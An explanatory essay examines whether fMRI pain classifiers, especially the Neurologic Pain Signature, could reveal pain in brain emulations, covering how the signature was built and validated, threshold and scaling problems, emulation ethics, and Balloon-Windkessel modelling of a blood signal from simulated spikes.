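# Applying fMRI pain classifiers to brain emulations that expose every spike and synapse

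## The question, and what a reader needs to know first

A pain classifier is a statistical rule that uses a recording of a person's brain to estimate how much pain they feel. The best-known ones use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks oxygen in the brain's blood. A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the activity of a particular animal's or person's brain, based on measurements of its cells and their connections. The question is whether such a classifier could show that an emulation is in pain.

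Like a living mouse, an emulated mouse could not report its pain, and it might have no body to flinch or limp with. An emulated person could talk only if engineers had connected the simulated speech areas to some kind of voice and the copying had left speech intact. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford philosopher with a background in computational neuroscience, warned in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations. A measure that worked directly on the brain would not require speech or behavior. But the most thoroughly tested brain-based pain measures depend on blood, which an emulation built from neurons and synapses does not have.

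### What the scanner measures

Blood carries oxygen on hemoglobin, and hemoglobin that has given up its oxygen slightly distorts the magnetic field around it. When neurons in a patch of brain become more active, nearby vessels widen and bring in more oxygen than the tissue uses. The share of oxygen-poor hemoglobin falls, and the scanner picks up a slightly stronger signal, called the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. It reflects neural activity indirectly and with a delay. A burst of activity that lasts a fraction of a second produces a rise that peaks about five seconds later and takes ten seconds or more to die away.

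The scan divides the brain into blocks called voxels, typically two or three millimeters on a side, and records one BOLD value per voxel every second or two. At three millimeters, a human brain of 1,200 cubic centimeters contains roughly 44,000 voxels. A voxel of that size holds hundreds of thousands of neurons in the cerebral cortex and many millions in the densely packed cerebellum. Its single value combines them all, so it can't separate excitatory neurons from inhibitory ones, or neurons involved in pain from the rest.

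A single BOLD value means little because the units are arbitrary and the signal drifts during a session, so researchers compare conditions. A volunteer lies in the scanner while a device heats the forearm, painfully on some trials and only warmly on others. The analyst then estimates, for each voxel, how much the signal changed during painful heat. The resulting list of numbers is called an activation map.

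A classifier learns from many such maps, each paired with a label, which is the answer it should learn to give. For pain, the label is usually the volunteer's own rating. The Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS), from 2013, is a fixed set of weights, one per voxel, produced by this kind of training. In healthy adults, it separates painful heat from harmless warmth well. Its output, the signature response, is calculated by multiplying each voxel's activation by its weight and adding up the products. Any connection between the signature response and felt pain comes from the labels, which an emulated mouse cannot provide.

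### Nociception, pain and suffering

Nociception is the nervous system's processing of stimuli that harm or threaten the body. It occurs even under general anesthesia. When a surgeon cuts the skin, nerve endings fire, signals travel up the spinal cord, and the heart may speed up, but the patient feels nothing. Pain is the felt experience. People who have lost a leg often feel burning or cramping in the missing foot, and this is pain even though no injury to the foot is causing it. Suffering is experience that is bad for the one who has it. It need not involve pain, as in grief, and someone who enjoys the burn of a very hot chili feels pain without suffering.

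Nociception would be the easiest of these to find in an emulation, since one could trace the simulated fibers from the skin and see whether they fire. The ethical worry is mostly about suffering, but the NPS targets pain, because the volunteers rated pain. Even if it transferred perfectly to an emulation, it would not show whether the experience was bad for the emulation.

### What counts as an emulation

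*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation produces the same outputs as a system when given the same inputs, by any internal means, while an emulation does so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. The report illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

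A simulation of a person in pain could groan at the right moments even if nothing inside it resembled the processing behind a human groan. A classifier trained on brains can plausibly apply only to a system with the same kind of internal activity, which an emulation is supposed to provide.

The phrase "at some chosen level" leaves open what an emulation must include. Zanichelli and colleagues treat three ingredients as most commonly necessary: the electrical activity of single neurons, the synaptic connections, and molecular information that tells cell types and synapses apart. They say that glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones and several other things might also matter. Blood flow is on neither list, and someone building an emulation to reproduce thought and behavior would probably leave it out.

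Whoever runs the emulation can read every simulated variable at every time step, without noise. In living brains, according to the same report, nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. Researchers have come closest in larval zebrafish, at about 80 percent, but with sampling rates well below the rate at which neurons fire. In people, surgeons and researchers have recorded up to about 100 of the brain's 86 billion neurons at a time from one high-density probe, usually for ten to twenty minutes during an operation.

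Full observability covers only what the model contains. If a model leaves out hormones, researchers can't measure them. Full observability also doesn't show that a model is accurate, because a crude model can be read as completely as a faithful one.

### What exists now

The most publicized attempt so far involves a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) announced on March 8 that the San Francisco company Eon Systems had put a fly's brain in control of a simulated body, and called the result "a real uploaded animal". Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), followed two days later and is much more modest.

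The brain model has about 140,000 neurons and roughly 50 million synaptic connections, taken from a connectome, a wiring map of a real fly's brain. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The program repeats a loop every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world, such as contact with sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model computes its response. Software then reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain toward the body, and passes their activity to movement controllers. The resulting movement changes what the fly senses next.

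The difficulty lies in those controllers. Engineers had already trained them to imitate a walking fly, so the brain model gives an instruction like "forward" or "turn" and the controller works out what six legs should do. Eon Systems chose by hand how strongly a given neuron should affect, say, turning speed. The company also concedes that the visual activity has little influence on behavior, and that learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. Andregg cites "91% behavior accuracy", but this is probably not a score for the embodied fly. Zanichelli and colleagues give the same figure for an earlier version of the brain model that had no body, which got 91% of 164 experimental predictions about feeding and grooming right.

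The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a few rules (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the connectome and produce much the same video. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* describes an experiment that supports this argument, in which Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington attached a simulated worm nervous system to a fly body and used deep reinforcement learning to get it walking. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report, told The Transmitter that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

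This criticism matters more for pain than for walking. If the virtual fly flinched, the movement would come from a controller trained to flinch, so its behavior would be almost no evidence about the state of its simulated neurons. The senses that the company describes (taste, smell, touch and vision) also don't include nociception.

More connectome models have appeared since. In September 2026 Google Research announced a map of an adult male fly with more than 166,000 neurons, according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026). It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, which the map behind Eon's model lacked. Hobbyists soon published demonstrations that used it to play video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, checked the available code and found that most of these demonstrations do not run a full loop from sensation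 to movement. Running that loop through an intact connectome is still a research problem.

Mammals are much further off. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and the largest piece of mouse brain densely reconstructed so far is one cubic millimeter of visual cortex, which contains about 120,000 neurons. Data is a bigger obstacle than computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse-scale model needs one or two terabytes of memory and a processing speed that a single modern chip can reach. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that a complete mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the automated tracing. Automation has improved since then, and the 2025 report estimates that correcting the tracing of cubic-millimeter volumes costs about as much as imaging them.

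A complete wiring map would not be enough to determine how each cell behaves. Because light scatters in tissue, single-cell imaging reaches only the top 1 to 1.5 millimeters of a mouse's brain. Modelers would have to infer most of the activity from structure, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

The largest volume of human brain imaged at synaptic resolution is also about a cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the whole. Mapping an entire human brain within a decade would take around 30,000 electron microscopes at current scanning speeds. Human-scale simulations exist, but none is based on a synapse-level map of a human brain. One of them, built with 86 billion simplified neurons, has parameters that researchers at Fudan University tuned against real fMRI data. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be feasible. If they are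 right, nobody will be able to check a human emulation against the original brain neuron by neuron. The BOLD signal would then be one of the few whole-brain measurements available for comparing the two, so computing it from an emulation would be useful for more than studying pain.

### Sandberg's precaution

People already disagree about whether virtual flies are conscious. Andregg wrote that nobody knows what the virtual fly experiences and that his company takes seriously the possibility that it experiences something. Mineault wrote that virtual fly brains are not conscious, partly in reply to people who feared that hobbyists were torturing one.

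Sandberg expected this sort of disagreement. His 2014 paper *Ethics of brain emulations* treats the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with the original animals. *Can software suffer?* (2014) quotes a definition of a successful emulation as one with an "internal causal structure that is essentially the same as the original brain". If a mouse's capacity to suffer depends on that structure, its emulation may be able to suffer too. Sandberg told Live Science that people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer and that there is no easy way to prove it. He therefore prefers to be "better safe than sorry" and thinks researchers should assume that an emulated animal may be as sentient as the real one, and treat pinching its simulated tail as they would treat pinching a real tail. They could give it virtual painkillers or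 leave the pain systems out of the model.

Someone who thinks experience depends on living tissue will reject the inference that an emulation can suffer if it has the structure of a brain. Sandberg's argument for caution requires only that this person be less than certain, because needless caution would prevent some experiments, while treating emulations cruelly may cause a great deal of pain.

The principle seems sound as a default, but a laboratory cannot use it to determine which of a thousand runs hurt, or whether the virtual painkiller worked. For human emulations, Sandberg suggests simply asking them. Their answers would also count as labels for a classifier. A laboratory would need another method for animals and for people who cannot answer.

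### From spikes to a signature response

Applying the NPS to an emulation takes four steps, which reproduce in software the route from a living brain's activity to the scanner and then to the classifier.

1. **Spikes.** Run the emulation with a painful stimulus and again with a harmless one, and record when every neuron fires, along with the activity at its synapses.
2. **Simulated blood signal.** Group the neurons into voxels and compute the BOLD signal that a scanner would have recorded from them. The equations for this are a forward model. They have to stand in for neurovascular coupling, the process by which neural activity changes local blood flow.
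3. **Activation map.** Compare the two runs voxel by voxel, and line the emulated brain up with the standard human brain on which the NPS weights have their positions.
4. **Signature response.** Multiply each voxel's activation by its NPS weight and add up the products.

Recording the spikes and doing the final arithmetic are both exact, but the steps between them are uncertain. The forward model needs values for how quickly and how strongly blood responds, and these can't be measured in an emulation without blood vessels. Aligning the brains is routine for a human emulation. For a mouse, someone must decide which regions correspond to which human ones, and for a fly it is unclear what the correspondence would be. Even if every earlier step goes well, the signature response can be misleading because of domain shift, a difference between the data that trained a classifier and the data it later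 meets.

No one appears to have run the NPS on an emulation, so the evidence comes from cases that each test one or more of these links. They include a human-scale simulation that researchers paired with a scan-trained predictor, and attempts to use the signature on brains unlike those it was developed on. Recordings from single cells and implanted electrodes are relevant to a different approach, which skips the blood signal altogether. Direct tests of the links matter because the weighted sum returns a number for any list of voxel values, even one from a badly wrong blood model, so a failure in the chain may not show in the result.

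## The Neurologic Pain Signature: how it was built and what its number means

In *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013) fitted the weights of the NPS to brain scans of 20 healthy volunteers whose forearms they heated. They then tested the classifier on 94 other people in three further studies. Anyone applying the NPS to an emulation would use the same weights, so what the result could mean depends on what the volunteers felt and rated, and on how the team turned their scans into a single number.

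### Fitting the weights

The team first found the temperatures that matched four points on a nine-point rating scale for each volunteer. Level 1 was harmless warmth, averaging 41.0 °C. Levels 3, 5 and 7 were increasingly painful heat, averaging 43.3, 45.4 and 47.1 °C. Each volunteer then went through 48 trials in the scanner, 12 at each level. Each trial began with a warning cue and an eight-second wait, followed by ten seconds of heat on the left forearm. The volunteer then had four seconds to recall and rate the pain.

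Averaging the 12 trials at each level left four activation maps and four average ratings per person, or 80 pairs in total. That is a very small training set for a classifier that has to weight thousands of voxels, so the team first used NeuroSynth, a database that pools published fMRI results by topic, to select only the voxels linked to the term "pain". Activity anywhere else has no effect on the signature response, as *The neurologic pain signature responds to nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory treatment vs placebo* (2022) states. If an emulation processed pain somewhere that earlier human studies had not linked to pain, the NPS would miss that activity.

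Even after this selection, there were far more voxels than maps. Ordinary regression fails here because countless sets of weights fit the 80 ratings perfectly, and most of them would not predict a new person's ratings well. So the team used LASSO-PCR, which works in three steps.

1. **Find the patterns.** Principal components analysis looks for groups of voxels that rise and fall together across the maps. Each map then becomes a short list of scores, one for each pattern, in place of thousands of voxel values. With 80 maps there can be at most 79 such patterns.
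2. **Predict the ratings from the scores.** The regression picks a constant b₀ and one coefficient bₖ for each pattern k so as to make this quantity as small as possible: Σᵢ (rᵢ − b₀ − Σₖ bₖzᵢₖ)² + λ Σₖ |bₖ|. Here rᵢ is the rating that goes with map i, and zᵢₖ is that map's score on pattern k. The first part measures the prediction error. The second part is the LASSO penalty, which grows with the size of the coefficients and pushes those of unhelpful patterns to exactly zero. The number λ sets how heavy the penalty is.
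3. **Convert back to voxels.** Each pattern is itself a list of voxel values, so multiplying every pattern by its coefficient and adding up the results gives one weight per voxel.

To check the method, the team fitted the weights to 19 volunteers and predicted the ratings of the 20th, repeating this until each volunteer had been left out once. The predictions were off by 0.96 points on average and had a correlation of 0.74 with the real ratings. The four levels were two points apart, so the average error was about half the gap between levels.

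### The formula and the signs of the weights

In symbols, the signature response is this sum:

response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here wⱼ is the weight of voxel j and aⱼ is its activation. The table shows the calculation for an invented brain with three voxels, first during painful heat and then during harmless warmth.

| Voxel | Weight | Activation, painful heat | Product | Activation, warmth | Product |
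|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Response** | | | **1.5** | | **0.55** |

Voxel 3 has a negative weight and its activity fell during the painful heat, so their product is positive and added 0.2 to the response. If its activity had risen by the same amount, the response would have been 1.1.

In the real NPS, a positive weight likewise means that more activity predicts more pain, and a negative weight means that more activity predicts less pain. *Effect sizes and test-retest reliability of the fMRI-based neurologic pain signature* (Han, Ashar and colleagues, 2022) lists eight regions where activity mostly rises with pain, including parts of the insula (a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain), the secondary somatosensory cortex, the thalamus and the middle of the cingulate cortex. Several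 of these are the main destinations of the fibers that carry nociceptive signals up from the spinal cord. Another of the eight, in the primary visual cortex, is harder to explain. Activity mostly falls with pain in seven other regions, which nociceptive fibers do not reach directly. Other research has tied these seven to emotion, control of the internal organs, social thinking, thinking about oneself and making decisions.

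The names "pro-pain" and "anti-pain" can mislead, because the weights describe how activity in a region helps predict pain, not whether it causes or prevents pain. The posterior cingulate cortex is one of the seven regions with mostly negative weights, but it also becomes less active during many demanding tasks that don't hurt. Silencing it in an emulation would probably raise the signature response, but that would be no reason to think the emulation had begun to feel pain.

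### What the four studies found

In the 20 original volunteers, Wager and colleagues tested whether the response could distinguish painful heat from harmless warmth, from waiting for the heat, and from recalling it afterward. They set a threshold and counted any response above it as pain. Sensitivity (the share of painful conditions above the threshold) and specificity (the share of painless ones below it) were both 94% or higher in all three comparisons. The threshold for distinguishing pain from warmth was 1.40.

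The second study applied the existing weights to 33 new people in a different scanner. Everyone received the same six temperatures, from 44.3 to 49.3 °C, and reported after each trial whether it had hurt and how strongly they had felt it. The NPS response correlated with the ratings at 0.73 and with the temperature at 0.65. Among the painful trials, it still predicted pain ratings after the team controlled for temperature, which should not happen if the NPS only registered heat on the skin. *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* (2015) also describes the response as following felt pain more closely than the stimulus, in both strength and timing.

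Both studies compared pain with mild or neutral experiences, so a measure of general alarm might also have told them apart. For the third study, the team recruited 40 people who still felt intensely rejected after a recent romantic breakup. In some trials they received painful heat or painless warmth, and in others they looked at a photograph of the ex-partner or a close friend. Thinking about the ex-partner was about as unpleasant as the painful heat and activated many of the same brain regions.

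The results were weaker here when the team used a threshold. At the first study's threshold of 1.40, the NPS separated heat from the ex-partner's photograph with 85% sensitivity and 73% specificity, so roughly one person in four had a response to the photograph that counted as physical pain. But when the team used a forced-choice test, which compares the two responses within each person to see only which is higher, the response to heat was higher in 95% of cases.

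| Comparison | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: painful heat and warmth | 1.40, fitted here | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Study 2: painful heat and warmth | 1.32, fitted here | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Study 3: painful heat and warmth | 1.40, from study 1 | 85% | 78% | 93% |
| Study 3: painful heat and ex-partner | 1.40, from study 1 | 85% | 73% | 95% |
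| Study 3: ex-partner and friend | 1.40, from study 1 | 27% | 88% | 56% |

The last row is reassuring because 56% is no better than guessing. The photographs differed greatly in how much they hurt emotionally, but the signature's response to them hardly differed.

Wager and colleagues also tested the weights within single regions that rejection had activated, including the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex. The weights from one region could usually separate heat from the photograph of the ex-partner, and forced-choice accuracy averaged 78% across the comparisons with warmth and with the photograph. Heat and the photograph apparently produce different patterns of activity within the same region. An emulation's voxels would therefore have to line up with the standard human brain within each region, as well as region by region.

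In the fourth study, 21 people received remifentanil, a strong opioid painkiller, while the heat trials continued. At the highest drug concentration, the signature response to painful heat was 53% lower. On some runs the participants knew they were getting the drug, and on others the team told them they were not. The reduction was the same either way, which suggests that the drug caused it rather than the expectation of relief. Of the 2013 studies, this one is the closest to a test of a virtual painkiller. If the rest of the chain worked, a response that fell by half in an emulation would be some evidence that the simulated drug had an effect.

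All four studies used heat on the forearms of healthy adults, whose average age was between 20 and 29. Later work has tested the NPS much more widely. By 2022 it had tracked evoked pain in 40 published samples, according to López-Solà, Harrison and Wager (2022). Nold, Tinnermann and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing neural responses to cutaneous heat and pressure pain in healthy participants*, applied it to 17-second bursts of heat and to pressure from an inflatable cuff, each at three painful intensities. The most intense heat produced the highest response. This may be because the NPS was trained on heat, but participants also rated the most intense heat as more painful than the most intense pressure, so the higher response may accurately reflect greater pain.

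### Why the threshold does not travel

Wager and colleagues estimated the threshold again for the second study and got 1.32. That study used a 3 tesla scanner instead of the first study's 1.5 tesla scanner, and field strength affects the size of the measured BOLD change. Because the weights stay the same, the response changes in proportion to the activations they multiply.

Suppose a different scanner measures every activation in the invented brain at 0.8 times its former value. The painful response falls from 1.5 to 1.2 and the warm one from 0.55 to 0.44. With the threshold still at 1.40, the painful heat is now classified as painless, although the person feels the same pain. The painful response is still higher than the warm one, so a forced-choice test gives the right answer on both scanners.

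The difference between 1.40 and 1.32 is small, but the scale can vary far more between studies. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* (2020) reports an average response of 0.12 for pain in the esophagus and about 0.04 for pain in the stomach. *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature against breathlessness* (2021) reports average responses from about 13 to 70, with the highest from a finger-movement task. A threshold of 1.40 applied to these averages would classify the finger movements as painful and the esophageal pain as not painful. Moving one's fingers doesn't hurt several hundred times as much as pain in the esophagus, so most of the gap must come from differences in the scanners, the units and the image processing.

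The response therefore has no unit that carries over between studies. In the study of internal organs, the forced-choice test still identified the noxious condition in 87% to 100% of participants, depending on the organ and the experiment, even though every average response was less than a tenth of 1.40. Researchers who combine data from several laboratories now often try to put the images on a common scale first. *Meta-analytic evidence for distinct neural correlates* (2026), which pools studies of placebo pain relief, harmonizes the images and then computes the same weighted sum as in 2013.

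This problem would be severe for someone computing a BOLD signal from an emulation. The forward model's settings determine the size of the activations, and the 1.40 threshold has no particular connection to those settings. Wager and colleagues could set a new threshold in the second study because 33 people had told them which trials hurt, and a threshold can't be fitted without such labels.

#### What forced choice leaves out

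Forced choice avoids the problem, but it can't show whether either condition hurts, because one of them always has the higher response. In the second study, Wager and colleagues sorted the trials that participants had called painless into strong warmth and mild warmth, and the forced-choice test distinguished the two with 100% accuracy. A perfect forced-choice score is therefore possible without any pain. The NPS is not very sensitive to warmth, though, since accuracy was close to chance when the team compared neighboring temperatures at the lower end of the range.

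A laboratory could use forced choice to test whether stimulus A is likely to hurt an emulation more than stimulus B, or whether a simulated painkiller has reduced the response. Forced choice alone could not show whether the emulation is in pain now. The laboratory would also need a comparison condition that it already knew to be painless, and even then the higher-scoring condition might be the equivalent of strong warmth rather than pain.

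A faulty blood model can also reverse the result of a forced-choice test. The weighted sum is linear, so subtracting the warm map from the painful one and then applying the weights gives the same answer as applying the weights to each map and then subtracting the responses. In the invented brain, both methods give 0.95. A forced-choice test checks whether this difference is above or below zero. Scaling all voxels by the same positive factor can't change its sign, but exaggerating activity in some regions and damping it in others can if the two conditions differ in opposite directions in different places.

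Changing the formula might fix the threshold problem. Han and colleagues also computed the cosine similarity, which divides the weighted sum by the overall sizes of the weight and activation maps: Σwⱼaⱼ / (√Σwⱼ² · √Σaⱼ²). Multiplying every activation by 0.8 leaves this unchanged, so a cosine threshold would still work on a new scanner that scaled activations this way. They also tried ordinary correlation, which additionally removes each map's average. In their data, neither measure did significantly better or worse than the plain sum. A2CPS's *Prior Neural Pain Signature Responses*, the documentation of a large American project on how acute pain becomes chronic, provides all three measures.

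The cosine discards the size of the response along with the scale of the units. In the invented brain, the painful and warm maps have cosines of 0.99 and 0.95, because they have much the same shape and differ mainly in strength. Their plain sums were 1.5 and 0.55. Han and colleagues kept the plain sum as their main measure, partly to allow comparison with earlier papers. They add that overall intensity may itself be part of how the brain responds to a strong stimulus.

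A low response is also hard to interpret because, as Wager and colleagues warn, their signature cannot rule out pain that arises from an unusual pattern of brain activity. They had in mind patients whose pain differs from that of healthy volunteers, but an emulation with a few misplaced connections might be a more extreme case. Its response could be low because it isn't in pain or because its pain involves a pattern of activity that the signature's weights don't fit.

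### How closely the number follows pain

The accuracies from 2013 come mostly from averages over many trials. Han and colleagues analyzed 15,940 single trials from 295 people in eight studies. None of this data had been used to fit the weights. They measured how well the response followed a person's own ratings from one trial to the next, and reported a very large effect (Cohen's d = 1.45).

This effect size sounds stronger than it is. Han and colleagues calculated the correlation between response and rating for each person, then measured how far those correlations lay above zero, relative to their spread. A large d means that almost everyone showed a positive correlation, but the correlations were modest, with study averages between 0.14 and 0.35. Even the highest average corresponds to only about 12% of the variation in a person's ratings, so the signature response is a poor guide to how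 much a single burst of heat hurt.

The NPS predicts pain ratings much better in combination with a second signature when trials are averaged. *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception* (2017) trained this second signature on the variation in ratings that the NPS and stimulus strength leave unexplained. Together, the two signatures accounted for about 26% of the variation in single-trial ratings. Averaging trials in groups of 25 with similar ratings raised the figure to 89%. Grouping trials this way makes prediction easier than it would be for 25 arbitrary trials, but most of the increase probably comes from random noise in the scans canceling out.

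Repetition also affects how consistent NPS results are across measurements. Han and colleagues measured this consistency with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is close to 1 if people keep their positions relative to one another across measurements and close to 0 if those positions shuffle at random.

| Interval between measurements | People | Average trials per person | NPS response | Pain ratings |
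|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves of one session | 295 | 69.5 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| About five days | 29 | 30 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| About one month | 40 | 5 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

The low reliability after a month may be due more to the use of only five trials than to the delay. Reliability above 0.75 is conventionally considered excellent, and Han and colleagues found that the NPS needs about 60 trials to reach that level. In the single-session studies, pain ratings reached it with one trial. The participants in the one-month study had chronic back pain, and their ratings of pressure on the thumb were even less stable than their brain responses.

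Most of these reliability figures compare painful heat with the scanner's baseline, the level of signal when nothing in particular is happening. When Han and colleagues instead subtracted the response to a lower temperature, the average reliability fell from 0.81 to 0.25, because subtraction combines the noise of both measurements and removes much of what is stable about a person. This need not undermine forced choice. Reliability here measures how consistently people are ranked by the size of the difference, while a forced-choice test uses only the direction of the difference within one person. That direction can be the same for everyone even when the ranking is unreliable.

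#### Comparing one person with another

The NPS is much weaker at predicting which people feel more pain. Across the eight studies, the correlation between people's average NPS responses and their average pain ratings was about 0.20. It was statistically significant in only one study, which adjusted the heat to each participant and found a correlation of 0.74. That study had only 17 participants, and small samples often produce inflated correlations, so the true correlation may be much lower. *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity* (2022) similarly reports that participants who rated intense heat as more painful did not show more brain activation.

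The ratings may be part of the explanation, since some people are more stoical than others and two people who feel the same might give different numbers. The scans also vary between people because head movement, breathing, heart rate and the properties of a person's blood all affect the BOLD signal. Han and colleagues conclude that the NPS can't replace asking people how much they hurt, and they recommend using it alongside those reports as a measure of pain-related physiology.

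Emulations would lack some of these sources of confusion. There would be no head movement, and a laboratory could compute the blood signal of two emulations with identical settings. Comparing them might therefore be fairer than comparing two living people. But identical settings might also hide a real difference if neural activity and blood flow were related differently in the two original brains and the settings suited only one of them.

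Other researchers have trained classifiers to predict who is more sensitive to pain. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*, used six datasets with 1,046 people in total. People's average ratings of laser pulses of one fixed energy ranged from 0.8 to 9.9 on a ten-point scale. The model's predictions correlated with sensitivity at 0.20 to 0.56, and the researchers found that training such a model reliably takes more than 150 people. A laboratory that wanted to know which of two emulated people felt a stimulus more would do better to start from this kind of model than from the NPS, although at these correlations the model would often pick the wrong person.

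## Computing a brain scan from spikes

The Balloon-Windkessel model is the usual tool for calculating the blood signal that an emulation lacks. Its equations turn the neural activity in one voxel into a BOLD signal. The model is named for the way small veins swell like a balloon when extra blood arrives, then empty gradually, like the air chamber (in German, *Windkessel*) that evens out the flow from a water pump. Researchers have used versions of the model since the late 1990s, and Fudan University's human-scale simulation, the Digital Brain, also uses it.

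### The Balloon-Windkessel model

The input is some measure of neural activity, z. *On a framework of data assimilation for neuronal networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses the average spike rate, which is the number of spikes in a pool of simulated neurons in each millisecond, divided by the number of neurons in the pool. Five quantities then follow, each depending on the ones before it. Inflow, volume and deoxyhemoglobin are given as multiples of their resting values, so 1.5 means 50% above rest.

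1. The vasodilatory signal, s, is the chemical push that widens small arteries. Neural activity strengthens it, it fades by itself, and it weakens further when inflow is already above normal: ds/dt = εz − κs − γ(f − 1). The coupling strength ε sets how much push a given amount of neural activity produces. The other two constants set how fast the signal fades (κ) and how strongly extra inflow counteracts it (γ).
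2. Blood inflow, f, rises while the signal is positive and falls while it is negative: df/dt = s.
3. Blood volume, v, grows when blood enters the veins faster than it leaves: τ dv/dt = f − v^(1/α). Here v^(1/α) is the outflow and τ is the average time that blood takes to pass through at rest. The vessel exponent α describes how much the veins stretch. If it is 0.32, doubling the flow raises the volume by only about 25%.
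4. Deoxyhemoglobin, q, is the hemoglobin that has given up its oxygen: τ dq/dt = f·E(f)/ρ − v^(1/α)·q/v. The first term is the amount arriving in the veins and the second is the amount leaving. The tissue extracts a fraction ρ of the oxygen at rest and a fraction E(f) = 1 − (1 − ρ)^(1/f) when inflow is f. This fraction shrinks as inflow rises, because faster blood spends less time next to the tissue.
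5. The BOLD signal, y, combines volume and deoxyhemoglobin: y = V₀[k₁(1 − q) + k₂(1 − q/v) + k₃(1 − v)]. V₀ is the share of the voxel that blood occupies at rest. The first term in the brackets describes the tissue around the vessels, the second describes the blood itself, and the third allows for blood taking the place of tissue. The three k values depend on the scanner.

In these equations, inflow stays at its resting value of 1 only if z is zero. Neurons fire even at rest, so a laboratory would have to subtract the emulation's resting activity before using the model. Otherwise the baseline would be a silent brain, and a region that became less active during pain could never produce a negative signal.

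The constants also determine the timing of the response. With the commonly used values κ = 0.65 and γ = 0.41 per second, inflow peaks about 1.9 seconds after a very brief burst of activity, and the BOLD signal peaks later still. Zhang and colleagues use 1.25 and 2.5, which move the inflow peak to about 0.8 seconds. Knowing an emulation's spikes isn't enough to choose between the two pairs.

Connecting detailed neurons to the model is technically easy. In *Differential covariance*, Lin, Krishnan and colleagues (2017) did it with a network of 80 cells from the cortex and thalamus, simulated in waking and several stages of sleep. They were testing a method for finding connections in scans, and artificial data suited this because they already knew the true connections. They didn't need the artificial scan to match any particular person's, whereas the NPS weights come from real scans.

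### A worked example

Suppose a painful stimulus keeps the neurons in one voxel active at a constant rate. After ten or fifteen seconds the blood settles into a steady state, where nothing changes and every left-hand side in the equations is zero. The equations then simplify:

s = 0, f = 1 + εz/γ, v = f^α, q = v·E(f)/ρ

Common values are ρ = 0.34, α = 0.32 and V₀ = 0.02. For a 1.5 tesla scanner, the usual formulas for the other constants are k₁ = 7ρ, k₂ = 2 and k₃ = 2ρ − 0.2, so k₁ = 2.38 and k₃ = 0.48. The table shows the results when the activity raises inflow by 50% and when the same spikes act through half the coupling strength.

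| Quantity | Full coupling | Half coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Inflow, f | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Volume, v | 1.139 | 1.074 |
| Fraction of oxygen extracted, E(f) | 0.242 | 0.283 |
| Deoxyhemoglobin, q | 0.810 | 0.893 |
| BOLD change, y | 1.92% | 1.11% |

With full coupling, the last line is 0.02 × (2.38 × 0.190 + 2 × 0.288 − 0.48 × 0.139), or about 0.0192. Total deoxyhemoglobin falls by 19% even though the veins hold 14% more blood, because the extra flow brings in much more oxygen than the tissue removes.

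The neurons behaved identically in both columns, but someone who saw only the second result might conclude that the stimulus had affected them much less. The signal fell by 42% rather than by half because the model's response flattens as inflow increases.

The other constants also affect the result. Zhang and colleagues set ρ to 0.8 and α to 0.2. With these values and the matching k values, a 50% rise in inflow gives a BOLD change of 1.68% instead of 1.92%.

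### From a blood signal to an activation map

The model produces a smooth, noiseless curve for every voxel. Four more operations turn these curves into maps like those Wager and colleagues used to train the NPS.

1. Sample the curve. The equations run in steps of about a millisecond, far more often than a scanner records. Lin and colleagues keep one value per second. Consagra and Lila (2026), in *Learned Hemodynamic Coupling Inference in Resting-State Functional MRI*, simulate a faster scan with a value every 0.72 seconds.
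2. Add noise. Zhang and colleagues add a random error to each sample. Bae and Cha (2025), in *CausalMamba*, use pink noise, in which slow drifts are stronger than fast flickers, and also imitate the effects of head movement.
3. Estimate the activations by regression. For voxel j, the analyst fits yⱼ(t) = aⱼx(t) + bⱼ + error, where x(t) is the expected BOLD response to the stimulus schedule and bⱼ is the baseline. The fitted aⱼ is the voxel's activation.
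4. Align the brain with the standard template. Software stretches and shifts the map until its anatomy matches the standard human brain.

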